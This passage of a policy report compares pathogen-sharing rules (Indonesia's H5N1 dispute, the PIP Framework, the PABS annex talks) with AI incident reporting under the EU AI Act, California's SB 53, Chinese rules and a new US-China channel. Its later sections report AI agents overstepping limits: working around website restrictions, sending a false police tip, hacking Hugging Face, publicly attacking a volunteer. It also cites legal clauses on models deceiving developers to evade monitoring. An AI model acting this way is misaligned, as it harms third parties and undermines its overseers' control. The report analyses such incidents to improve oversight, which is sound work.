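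Critics also argued that the refusal put everyone at risk, whether or not it was legal. David Heymann, WHO's head of communicable diseases, made this argument to reporters in August 2007, according to CIDRAP. Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, called the refusal potentially dangerous for global public health, but thought any solution had to address why other developing countries sympathised with it.

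It is hard to say how much damage the halt did. H5N1 never began to spread easily between people, and WHO already had older Indonesian strains to make vaccine from. But a change that made the virus more contagious or resistant to drugs would probably have appeared first in a country with many cases, and for most of 2007 foreign laboratories had almost no recent Indonesian samples to check for one.

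### Did the IHR require Indonesia to send samples?

The revised IHR took effect on 15 June 2007, during the dispute. That May, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan told the World Health Assembly that countries that did not share bird flu viruses would fail the IHR. The US delegation went further and said that withholding viruses would violate the regulations.

Their argument, as Fidler sets it out, starts from the duty to give WHO detailed "public health information" about any event that could become an international emergency. A good-faith reading of that phrase would include the virus, because WHO cannot assess a new strain without it. In May 2006 the Assembly urged members to send biological materials to the collaborating centres as part of complying early with the new rules. A state that has accepted a treaty must also not undermine its purpose before it takes effect, so on this view Indonesia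 was at fault even before the rules took effect in June 2007.

The opposing reading relies on the wording of the texts. The IHR's list of what a government must send after notifying does not include samples. Article 46, on transport, uses the separate term "biological substances". A draft from January 2004 would have required "information, materials and samples" after a suspected deliberate release, but the negotiators dropped that requirement. The 2006 resolution refers to information *and* biological materials, which suggests that its drafters saw them as different things. A former Indonesian ambassador in Geneva made the same point more bluntly in The Jakarta Post's *The responsible virus and sharing benefits* (2008), arguing that the rules cover information and that Indonesia was sharing information.

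The second reading is more convincing. Governments knew in 2004 that some countries were withholding samples, and they still did not write a duty to share them into the IHR. They later spent four years negotiating a separate arrangement for pandemic flu and have now spent more than a year on one for other pathogens, which would be odd if they believed the IHR already settled the question.

The ambassador's claim about information was slightly overstated. In June 2008 the health ministry stopped announcing each bird flu death as it happened. This affected what the public heard more than what WHO heard, but it made Indonesia's assurances harder to accept.

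Neither side wanted a ruling, and the World Health Assembly's resolution of May 2007 affirmed both the International Health Regulations and states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. It asked the Director-General to set up a vaccine stockpile, report on patents and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. Other states needed Indonesia's samples and had to bargain for them. Fidler concluded that the resolution had shown other governments that withholding samples works.

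### The PIP Framework

The bargaining lasted until April 2011. Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih succeeded Supari in October 2009. She had been the lead author of *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), in which Indonesian officials gave their own account of the dispute and asked for sovereignty, transparency and equity.

The 2009 flu pandemic also gave the talks an example of unequal access to vaccine. Rich countries had bought most of the supply in advance, and Australia made the manufacturer CSL fill domestic orders before exporting to the United States. WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but the first arrived only in January 2010, after the worst had passed in much of the world. These deliveries began more than a year before the Assembly adopted the PIP Framework in May 2011, so they are better evidence of what donations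 produce without a contract than of what the framework achieved. In an interview, *One world, one health*, the Hong Kong virologist Malik Peiris nevertheless cites them as a first result of the framework.

The framework is a resolution and does not bind governments as a treaty would. Two standard contracts give it legal force.

SMTA 1, the contract for laboratories inside the network, applies to a laboratory once it accepts its role there. The country that sends a virus agrees that other members may use it and that WHO may pass it to outsiders who sign the other contract. In return, laboratories must credit the scientists who collected the sample and try to involve them in the research. Neither sender nor recipient should seek patents on the material itself. WHO runs an online register that shows where each virus has gone. These terms address most of Indonesia's complaints from 2006, but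 not the price of vaccines.

The contract for everyone outside the network, SMTA 2, deals with that. WHO negotiates it separately with each company, university or institute that receives pandemic flu viruses. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these six commitments:

1. Donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced.
2. Reserve at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine for WHO at affordable prices, again as it is produced.
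3. Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine.
4. Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices.
5. License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
6. License its technology without royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO.

The percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%. Companies that make other products, such as tests, choose one commitment from a less demanding list, and universities only have to consider contributing.

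The words "as it is produced" matter most, because they mean that a factory that makes 50 million doses a month and has promised 10% must give WHO five million doses that month, without first filling richer customers' orders. But the contract binds the company, not the country where the factory is, so a government that acted as Australia did in 2009 could still hold the doses at the border.

Companies that use the network also pay a yearly partnership contribution, whether or not there is a pandemic. Together they owe $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010, split according to the size of their flu business. Most of the money pays for laboratories, surveillance and planning in poorer countries, and WHO holds the rest for the next pandemic. Companies had paid about $200 million by 2020, and full payments from 2012 to 2026 would total $420 million. By about 2020, WHO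 put the vaccine promised at more than 400 million doses, enough to give one dose to about one person in twenty worldwide.

No flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. COVID-19 did not test the framework, which applies only to influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, not to seasonal flu.

The framework also barely covers genetic sequences. It encourages laboratories to share them, but a company has to sign SMTA 2 only when it receives physical material. This gap mattered little in 2011, because vaccine makers generally needed the virus itself. By 2020 Moderna could design a vaccine in two days from a sequence on a public website. A company that did the same with a new flu virus would have no obligations to WHO under the contract unless it had already signed for some other reason.

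### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

COVID-19 revived Indonesia's argument and strengthened the evidence for it. Companies around the world freely used the genome sequence China released, but two years later only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first vaccine dose. Caribbean countries told negotiators this July that after countries had promptly shared pathogens, the Caribbean was left at the back of the queue because it had little money to spend.

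The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, which places access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits on "an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce, at least half of it as a donation. Governments could not agree how the system would work and left the details to an annex. Until they finish it, no country can sign the agreement, which needs 60 countries to take effect (Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*).

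Governments missed the May 2026 deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) collects what they told the meeting. Nearly every developing country asked for binding contracts. Namibia warned against a text that used "shall" for access obligations and "options" for benefits. China called the present arrangement inequitable and wanted rules with enough legal certainty to change it. The paper's publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries and selects statements accordingly, but the European Union and Canada mostly spoke of compromise and did not promise contracts.

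### Two designs

At the talks in July 2026, each side presented a complete system. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), published in the Geneva Telegram of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, compares the two. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts. They differ on where the data should be held, the terms on which users may access it, and when a company's obligations begin.

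The African Group proposes a federated model. A country that finds a dangerous pathogen sends samples to a reference laboratory under a standard contract, with an identifying code that stays attached. It keeps the sequence in a national or regional database. Researchers register once with a WHO hub, which sends each request to the database that holds the data. The analysis runs there, and the researcher receives only the results unless the country allows a download. A manufacturer must also accept the country's data terms and sign a contract with WHO to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost (Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks: What Are The Two Models for Sharing Pathogens?*).

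In the European Union's hybrid model, the supplying country chooses one of three sets of terms, which the proposal's own slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), compare to traffic lights. Under green, a recipient signs a shipping agreement with no duty to share benefits. Under orange, it also promises to sign a benefit contract later. Under red, it gets nothing until it has signed the benefit contract. Sequences go to databases that WHO recognises, some of which would not require users to register. Countries may also share through other routes.

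| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are kept | National or regional databases, reached through a WHO hub | Public or registered databases recognised by WHO |
| What a researcher receives | Results of an analysis, and the sequence if the country agrees | The sequence |
| When a manufacturer signs a benefit contract | Before access | Before access, after it or not at all, as the country chooses |
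| Sharing by other routes | No | Yes |

Developing countries object mainly to the green light. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, calls that kind of open route "unconditional access" in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026). The Europeans can answer that no country has to choose green, but a country that chooses another option can still be undercut, because a virus that crosses a border has more than one possible supplier. If Uganda chose red and a neighbour with the same virus chose green, companies would go to the neighbour, and Uganda's contract would be worth nothing. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, point out that the orange light sets no date for signing and no consequence for a company that never signs.

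The dispute over databases is about whether users must identify themselves. If users can download a sequence anonymously, as they can from GenBank, WHO cannot know which of them later made a vaccine from it. Developing countries therefore want every user to register. GISAID already requires this, apparently without deterring contributors. In July negotiators were open to making users accept terms before they get a sequence, but had not agreed whether those terms should mention benefits (Third World Network).

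The federated model goes much further than registration. The proposal compares it to a European network for human genome data that answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes, so it need not be slow. But to trace an outbreak, scientists line up hundreds of sequences from many countries and look for small differences. If each country keeps its sequences in its own database, somebody has to build software that can compare them across all the databases, and every database has to be running when an outbreak starts. Many of the countries that would host these databases lack the laboratories and computers today, so the African Group also asks for money to build them.

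### Where the talks stood in November 2026

Negotiators held their ninth round from 2 to 13 November. Algeria, for the African Group, asked to discuss the federated model. Indonesia, for the Group for Equity, a coalition of developing countries, insisted that no country wanted to depend on "charity" in the next pandemic (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia's position had hardly changed since Supari stopped sharing samples nineteen years earlier.

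Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits at the end of the round. Negotiators had still not reached an agreement, and three more rounds will follow from January to March 2027 (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Governments reaffirmed their aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

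Much of the draft is unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that governments broadly agree on the steps after a country detects a pathogen: assess the risk, notify WHO, share the material and sequence through designated laboratories and databases, and attach a permanent identifying code. Many developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others object that a laboratory might find a new virus in a remote bat cave that threatens nobody.

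Governments have not agreed to make any of these steps a legal duty. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that they would not accept any obligation to share as long as rich countries refused to share benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. Indonesia took the same position in 2007. It may be shrewd bargaining, but it also means that after five years of talks on a pandemic treaty, no rule yet obliges a government to hand over a dangerous virus.

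### Whether linking sharing to benefits speeds it up

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, supports the donations but opposes making them a condition of access. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, gives three reasons. Companies can often get a pathogen from somewhere else, so the condition gives little leverage. Restrictions on data obstruct the joint work that produces vaccines quickly. Proving that a product came from a specific sequence may also be technically impractical.

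Zika supports the first reason. In 2016, while the virus was spreading in Brazil, the country's access laws held up samples and data that foreign researchers wanted. Then Zika reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, where the CDC could collect its own samples, and the negotiations became pointless (*Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*). Indonesia's leverage lasted longer because its branch of H5N1 was circulating almost nowhere else and still passed mostly from birds to people. A virus that starts a pandemic will not stay in one country for long, so a supplier's bargaining power is greatest before anyone knows how dangerous the virus is, and is largely gone within weeks.

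Pakistan's delegate replied in November that a sequence being available somewhere does not mean companies can get it in time, lawfully and with a record of where it came from. This reply has some force for large vaccine makers, which want legal certainty before they invest, but less in an emergency, when the first usable sequence is enough.

The evidence on whether conditions delay sharing is mixed. Another case besides Zika is Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that a doctor in Saudi Arabia found in 2012. He sent a sample to a laboratory in Rotterdam, which applied for a patent and required other laboratories to sign a transfer agreement. Saudi officials complained that this delayed work on tests, which the laboratory denied. In this case, a rich country's institution set the conditions and the supplying country objected. Removing every condition would not remove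 every delay, since Vietnam had difficulty sending flu samples in 2007 because of shipping rules unrelated to benefits.

The early work on COVID-19 is the best case for unconditional access. *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023) reports that a vaccine went into production 66 days after the sequence appeared online, and that some people feared a benefit system would slow this down. But COVID-19 also gave poor countries their strongest reason to attach conditions next time.

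African countries reported meningitis more readily once reporting brought them vaccine. They were sharing reports, not samples, and the reward went promptly to the country that had reported. The PIP Framework's main reward, by contrast, is vaccine in a future pandemic, which WHO would distribute by need, so a country would get much the same whether or not it had sent the virus. China's sharing of H7N9 was uneven even though the same contracts were in force throughout, which fits this weak link between sharing and reward.

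Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 7* (2026) proposes moving the obligation to the point of sale. Governments in the treaty would require any company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show a binding agreement with WHO to supply it to poorer countries. Nobody would have to trace a sequence, and scientists could share freely. Regulators have power over companies, so this would probably be easier to enforce than either model under discussion.

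The proposal would be hard to enforce. The United States, the largest medicines market, has left WHO and is unlikely to join, so a company could still sell there without signing. Enforcement would then depend mostly on Europe and other rich markets, whose governments have resisted binding terms. Companies would also have to sign years before a pandemic, because no health minister would keep a vaccine off the market during one over an unsigned contract. Developing countries would be giving up the one thing they control in exchange for a promise that other governments will enforce the agreement, and their hesitation is understandable after 2020.

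The federated model carries a different risk, which the African Group's proposal does not address. It leaves each government in charge of its own data, on the assumption that governments want to share on fair terms. If such a system had existed in January 2020, the authorities that had told laboratories to publish nothing would have controlled China's database.

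## Existing duties and channels for AI warnings

No treaty comparable to the IHR obliges governments to warn each other about dangerous AI. As of December 2026, the existing duties fall on companies, which must report serious incidents to a regulator. The only channel so far for warnings between rival governments is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up, and neither has published rules for it.

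### What companies must report

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the regulator of the member state where they happened. The regulator must then tell the European Commission immediately. An incident is serious if an AI system leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has sought to postpone most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, so for now the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models matter more.

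Developers of those models, which include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines in days for these reports and for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories, but the Act's reporting duty applies to any company that offers such a model in Europe.

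California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to harm such as death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
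- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

China has no single law on AI incidents. Its cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025, apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services through one, and cover harm from attacks, software defects and breakdowns. An AI agent that broke into a company's computers would fall under them if the damage was large enough. Separate 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to report illegal content their systems produce, but set no deadline.

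| Rules | Who receives the report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulator of the member state | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| EU code of practice, most powerful models | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
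| SB 53, imminent danger of death or serious injury | An authority able to act, such as the police | 24 hours |
| China, critical infrastructure | Sector regulator and police | 1 hour |
| China, most other networks | Provincial internet regulator | 4 hours |

For the most serious incidents, a Chinese provincial regulator has one more hour to tell the national regulator, so Beijing could know within five hours. A Californian developer has up to 15 days to report to a state office, which may pass the report to the federal government but does not have to. If Chinese officials called Washington about an incident involving an American model, American officials might not yet know about it.

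Unlike the IHR, these laws have penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the laws cover warnings only within a country or, in Europe's case, within the EU, and none requires anyone to warn countries beyond that. The AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement with them.

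Chinese regulations from 2021 give makers of software and network equipment two days to report a security flaw in their products to the industry ministry. By contrast, they forbid people who find an unpublished flaw from passing it to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found a dangerous flaw in an American AI product could therefore tell the company but not the American government.

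### The American and Chinese texts

On 20 September 2026, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a notification system between the two countries for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Bessent did not explain how it would work.

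Within a week, both governments had published the agreement, each in a single sentence. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general, but taken literally, "super intelligence" would exclude an ordinary AI program that shuts down a hospital.

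Neither sentence includes the national security qualification, so the channel could cover a wider range of incidents than Washington first proposed. Military incidents may go through a different channel. The Chinese list of results, published by Xinhua, also records that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it does not connect this with AI.

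In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, The Straits Times reported. He described the channel as a way for either nation to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

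That description, the fullest official account of the channel, allows warnings but does not require them. If "its models" means the sender's own, the channel would cover a warning from Washington to Beijing about an American system, but not necessarily about a Chinese one that American researchers had found misbehaving. Article 9 of the IHR covers the equivalent case for disease, in which one state finds a risk in another's territory.

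Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit there. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Bessent said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that commitment in a written statement. None of this settles how the incident channel will work.

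### What the two governments have not decided

The only published test for whether an incident triggers a warning is that it be "serious." Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notice each side would give, and Bessent's November description did not clarify either point.

A day or two before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent runs the Treasury, which does not supervise AI laboratories, so the officials who negotiated the channel may not operate it.

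**How fast.** Bessent's word was "promptly". The IHR at least give a number of hours.

In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok cite this as an example of the patchy record of direct lines between the two countries. The line did not help because nobody was obliged to answer it. WHO has Focal Points whose job is to answer. Nothing published about the AI channel includes an equivalent, though the two governments may have agreed on one in private.

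Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism does not need strategic trust, only recognition that both countries are vulnerable. He wants designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, so that officials can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. These are reasonable proposals, but the published texts include none of them. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought the two sides could easily set up such a mechanism but doubted that they would use it effectively.

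Lim and Kok also note that the channel has no role for companies. This is a serious gap, since the developer usually knows what its model has done before any official does. It is also delicate to fill. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of campaigns to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output. China called the charge groundless. A warning about a Chinese model that Washington believed to be a copy would also carry that accusation.

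Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability between China and the US more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

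### Eight criteria for an international alarm

Researchers have drafted the kind of trigger list that the two governments lack. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared incident rules in health, finance, aviation, nuclear safety and AI, and reduced 27 possible factors to eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An official applies them in order:

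1. **Cause.** Was AI one of the causes? The answer can carry a level of confidence.
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude the incident, for example because the use was military?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did an AI system help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or has the developer lost control?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, officials assess them together.
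5. **Harm.** Does it fall into a recognised category of harm, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5) on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversible harm.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Officials *escalate* an incident that needs international coordination, send an *alert* about one that other countries should know of, and *discard* the rest. Meeting criterion 3 is enough for escalation. Otherwise, officials normally escalate only when the harm is severe and spreading across borders.

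The third criterion copies the short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that governments must always report under Annex 2 of the IHR. In the companion post, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado explain that waiting for harm would be a mistake here because the time to intervene is short and nobody sees the whole path from the leak or the dangerous answer to the eventual victim.

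The AI version is less precise than the WHO rule in one respect. A laboratory can test for smallpox, and two laboratories will usually agree, but Gomez and Machado themselves list loss of control among the areas where definitions are weakest. A developer whose agent ignored one instruction for ten minutes could disagree in good faith with a regulator about whether that was a loss of control. The condition therefore leaves a good deal of discretion, although it is one of three meant to leave none.

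### Ten incidents put through the criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked, state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
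| Thousands of users made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users, from several companies | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence (the GRU) funded influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate |
| A GRU-linked network of websites seeded false stories into AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
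| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for single, severe events with a clear AI cause. In the espionage case they led to immediate escalation. But escalation means coordinating internationally, including with the government suspected of sponsoring the attack. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria because officials can rarely establish it early, and because the IHR also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving it out helps officials decide whether to raise the alarm, but it doesn't help an American official decide whether to tell Beijing about an attack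 that Washington blames on Beijing.

The discarded cases are more worrying than the escalated ones. The ricin plot was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. An official applying Annex 2 to a disease would count uncertainty towards escalation, since an unknown cause is a reason to answer yes to one of the four questions. Without a strict first step, officials would have to examine every crime committed by someone with a chatbot account. But a case in which AI did help a poisoner would look much like the ricin plot in the first few days.

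Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own but follow existing laws, which often leave out military uses. This may exclude the incidents that two nuclear powers most need to warn each other about.

The results for the Grok images and for psychological harm are hard to reconcile with the rules. Gomez and colleagues report that they escalated both at the severity step after treating many small cases as one. But they also found that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. Each reached level 3 in several categories, and the rules have no way to combine these. The escalations therefore seem to have rested partly on the researchers' judgement that such harm was obviously severe.

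The test is useful for finding gaps but provides little evidence that the criteria are accurate. The people who designed the criteria also applied them, using ten incidents they had chosen to cover the main kinds of risk, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. Nobody has yet asked many officials to judge the same AI incidents separately, as Haustein and colleagues did for the IHR instrument. The paper also tests only the classification. It sets no deadline for the warning and names no one to receive it.

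### Faults in current law

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 and found four faults that would cause companies to miss or misclassify incidents.

For international warnings, the most important gap in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 is that both mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The four outcomes that must be reported under the AI Act are all harms that have already happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is hurt. That harm happens later and elsewhere, perhaps in another country, so the developer that saw the theft may never learn that it has to report it. Only SB 53's clause about a model that deceives its developer applies without confirmed harm. The EU's code of practice would probably lead the companies that signed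 it to report the theft itself, within its five-day limit for breaches.

Lim and Kok describe a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If OpenAI had lost control of the agents, the incident would meet Gomez's third criterion. But SB 53 would require a report only if the hack had killed or injured someone or done catastrophic damage, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

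The laws also assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but millions together would score 4 or 5. By contrast, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires European banks to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

Some reporting thresholds are impossible to apply quickly, and others are too high. To report a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act, a company first has to work out which EU laws protect those rights and what counts as breaking them. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are clear, but a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both. DORA's thresholds are between these extremes, and include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected member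 states.

The fourth fault, which appears in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* but is not among Gomez and Machado's three, is that some harms have no beginning or end. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule built around events would trigger either every week or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud: agree on categories, measure the usual level continuously, and report abnormal rises. This could work for a national regulator, but it is less relevant to a line for urgent warnings between rivals, at least until companies measure the same things in the same way.

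Better wording would not be enough, because the people who see a danger first have the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues use this to argue for mandatory reporting by developers. However, developers could not have reported the Russian influence campaigns, which left no sign in their systems. Only intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors found them. These groups play the role that ProMED and newspapers play for WHO, but no international body is responsible for collecting their reports and asking governments to verify them.

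### The false tip in Philadelphia

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during testing or internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

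In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it did no known damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police still called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

Probably no AI incident law required Anthropic to report the incident. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of SB 53 and the harms in the AI Act. Getting around a website's restriction does not necessarily deceive the developer, and one false tip would be weak evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the tip alone might have been discarded. Together with the other cases, it would justify an alert because they share a root cause and reveal a weakness that other companies'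 agents may also have, but someone had to connect the cases first.

A reporting deadline would have helped less than the police complaint suggests. California's 15-day limit starts at discovery, and the EU code's limits start when the company becomes aware of its model's role, so neither covers the time before anyone notices. The IHR have the same gap, as this year's Ebola epidemic showed. But a company is better placed than a rural clinic to notice a problem, because it normally records what its models do during tests and can search those records. Requiring companies to review these records within a few days of each test would have shortened the delay more than a faster reporting deadline.

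The police had the tip all along but no evidence that a machine had sent it. If the website had belonged to a police force in China, officials there might have traced the message to an American company before the company knew about it, and wondered whether someone had sent it on purpose. A false tip that did no damage hardly counts as a "serious incident", so it's unclear whether either government would use the new channel for it, even though a short explanation would take almost no effort.

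## Which parts of the health system carry over to AI

Health officials deciding whether to report an unusual event abroad can use the four questions of the decision instrument. AI officials have no similar tool for deciding whether to report an event such as a false tip on a foreign police website. The decision instrument could be adapted to AI with one change. Other parts of the health system would be harder to adapt because they rely on outsiders being able to test a sample, the details of a danger mostly helping defenders, and a day's delay being tolerable.

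| Part | In health | Closest AI counterpart | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Short list and four questions | The same, with a new fourth question | Mostly |
| Reporter | National IHR Focal Point | A government office that companies must tell | Only where a law makes companies report |
| Outside sources | Doctors, newspapers, ProMED | Security researchers, victims, incident databases | For public systems, but not for a company's internal tests |
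| Verification | WHO's request, then laboratory tests | Repeating the failure on the same model | Only if the recipient can run the model |
| Alarm | PHEIC | A public alert | Poorly while the flaw has no fix |
| Technical exchange | Samples and sequences | Test methods, examples of failures, model weights | Well for test methods |
| Reward | Aid, vaccine | A fix, legal protection, warnings in return | Weakly so far |

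### What should set off a warning

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, uses fixed thresholds instead of questions. Each government would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Officials could apply these thresholds easily, but $200,000 is very low. An AI agent that deleted one mid-sized company's database could exceed it, and the two governments might soon exchange more reports than they had time to read. Edelstein and colleagues accepted the false alarms from the IHR flowchart only if notifications stayed few. The thresholds also count only harm that has already happened, and Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in existing laws.

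*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) avoids that weakness. Before releasing a powerful model in the United States, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose, for example, an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer would then report any event that weakened a claim in the argument. If it had claimed that people without security training could not use the model to break into a realistic network, and one of them did, that would be an incident even if no damage followed. Like the IHR question about unusual events, this test compares what happened with what experts expected. But each company would write its own case, so a company that claimed less would have less to report, and an American and a Chinese company could treat the same event differently.

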